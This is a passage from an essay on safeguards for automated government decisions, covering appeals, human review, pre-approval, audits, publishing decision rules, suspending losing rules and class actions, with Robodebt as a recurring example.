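Two-thirds of the wrong rulings remain uncorrected after both safeguards. Even an excellent appeal tribunal would correct only 21 of the original 500, because most of them never reach it.

Better safeguards help less than one might expect.

| Change | Wrong rulings left |
|---|---|
| None | 329 |
| Three in ten appeal instead of one | 287 |
| Everyone who appeals wins | 315 |
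| Reviewers catch 60% instead of 30% | 188 |

Better review helps most here, but it takes a lot of time. At ten minutes a ruling, 10,000 reviews take about 1,670 hours, or 11 hours for every error caught at the 30% rate. If reviewers also wrongly change 1% of the 9,500 correct rulings, they create 95 new errors, which offset most of the 150 they correct.

More appeals would also require more tribunals. Boughey (2026) notes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. A claimant who can write an appeal in five minutes may wait longer for a hearing. An appeal that only repeats the original check, as in South Africa, will not reach a 60% success rate no matter how many people use it.

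The calculation changes if the errors have a common cause. Suppose 400 of the 500 come from one faulty rule and the other 100 are unrelated mistakes. Correcting the rule leaves 100 errors. Review then catches 30, seven people appeal and about four win, so about 66 wrong rulings remain instead of 329. The gap could be wider, because a reviewer who works from the same faulty rule as the software will catch none of the 400.

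### Approving a system before anyone uses it

Green proposes that governments stop relying on individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system before the agency could use it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards similarly argue for compulsory impact assessments, either while an agency is designing a system or before it buys one.

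*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. A congressional committee that approved one high-impact system a week would need more than eight years to get through them. Existing procedure can also be slow. According to Caputo, regulators took three years, received 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page explanation to change one number in a limit on air pollution.

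A specialist body could work faster. In September 2026 a committee of the British Parliament recommended creating one with the power to test AI systems before release and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, reply that a single regulator may not know enough about every field in which people use AI. It would also be one step further from voters than a parliamentary committee.

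The more serious problem is that whoever approves a system depends on the description they receive. Cabinet approved Robodebt from a document that did not mention averaging. Canada's federal questionnaire, which sets stricter requirements for automated systems with greater impact, might not have caught the problem either. Daly points out that Robodebt could have scored as low-impact because a government can reverse a debt. A legislature that has voted for a system may also find it harder to admit later that the system is faulty.

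Software also changes after approval. Caputo proposes that an agency keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests and versions, and go through a new procedure whenever an update effectively changes the rule the system applies. This would cover cases where a supplier quietly replaces the language model behind a benefits decision. It would not have caught the problem with the Australian job-seeker penalties, which arose because the software was not updated when the law changed.

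### Auditing the results

An audit checks a sample of rulings to see how often the system is wrong and whether the errors have a pattern. It can take much less time than reviewing every ruling. If an expert spends two hours on each of 400 randomly chosen rulings, the audit takes 800 hours, about half the time the ten-minute reviews take. With an error rate of 5%, it should find about 20 wrong rulings, and if 16 of them share a cause, the agency has found its faulty rule.

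In the lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, UK Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) notes that a well-designed system can help by recording how it reached each ruling. But this works only if officials can understand the record, and they may not if the system is a complex learned model.

An audit is also only as reliable as the standard it uses. The Australian job-seeker software passed tests against requirements that were out of date. This matters for Caputo's proposal that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems properly. Deference would give agencies a strong reason to pay for audits, but it would also make a careless audit worse than none, because an agency could use it in court to defend an unlawful rule. A judge should therefore decide independently what the statute means, and defer at most on how accurately the system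 applies it.

### Publishing the rules

If an agency publishes its decision rules, not every claimant has to understand them. One welfare lawyer who finds that the software leaves out an exception can help everyone affected by the omission. Publishing the rules of a rule-based system takes modest work because they are already written down, though someone has to explain them and keep them current.

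Agencies object that publishing their rules helps people cheat. A person who knows that the tax office checks every claim above £5,000 can claim £4,990. The objection is strong for rules that select people for inspection, which an agency could reasonably show to an independent auditor instead. It is much weaker for rules that decide what people are entitled to, because the conditions for a benefit are supposed to be public already and a claimant who learns and meets them is not cheating.

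Publishing a learned model is also less useful, because a welfare lawyer couldn't interpret its millions of weights. It would be more useful to publish the model's error rates for different groups and let outsiders submit test cases.

### Suspending a rule that keeps losing

A legislature could require an agency to stop using a rule after it has lost a set number of appeals on the same ground, until it changes the rule or wins in a higher court. The British regulator's draft guidance treats frequent reversals by human reviewers as a possible sign of a fault in the system, but does not require the agency to switch the system off.

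Lost appeals have to be counted separately for each ground. In the example, the agency makes 10,000 rulings, gets 500 wrong, and loses 21 appeals. If the faulty rule causes 400 of the 500 errors, it should account for about 17 of those losses, while the other four would have various causes. A limit of five losses on any one ground would stop the faulty rule and leave the rest of the system running, whereas a limit of five losses in total would shut down the whole system even though 95% of its rulings were right.

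The public bears the cost, because the agency may pay people who are not entitled to the money, or fail to collect real debts, while it waits for a higher court to rule. The agency could limit these losses by suspending only new penalties and recoveries.

An agency can also avoid the limit by giving in to claimants who look likely to win, as Robodebt officials did. The count would therefore have to include cases the agency concedes, and tribunals would have to publish their decisions. Even then, an agency might fight every early appeal harder to keep its count low, which would hurt the first people to appeal.

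### Suing as a group

Group litigation combines many people's claims in one case, so they can share the cost of examining the software, and one order can cover everyone. It led to both the Robodebt refunds and the reinstated humanities grants. Sales expects judicial review to fill gaps between regulators and thinks its judgments can also guide agencies before they act.

Class actions are expensive, and costs could add A$73.5 million to the 2026 Robodebt settlement. They also need lawyers or funders who think they can win, and who will prefer cases with large, easily calculated losses. A thousand people wrongly refused an appointment may therefore have a good case but find nobody willing to pay for it.

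The greatest weakness of litigation is that it comes late. The Robodebt class action recovered money, but by the time it began the government was already giving up the method. Courts also cannot always restore what people lost. Daly gives the example of British school-leavers whose grades a formula marked down in 2020. A judge could have declared the grades unlawful, but would have been very unlikely to order a university to admit a student whose place had gone to someone else.
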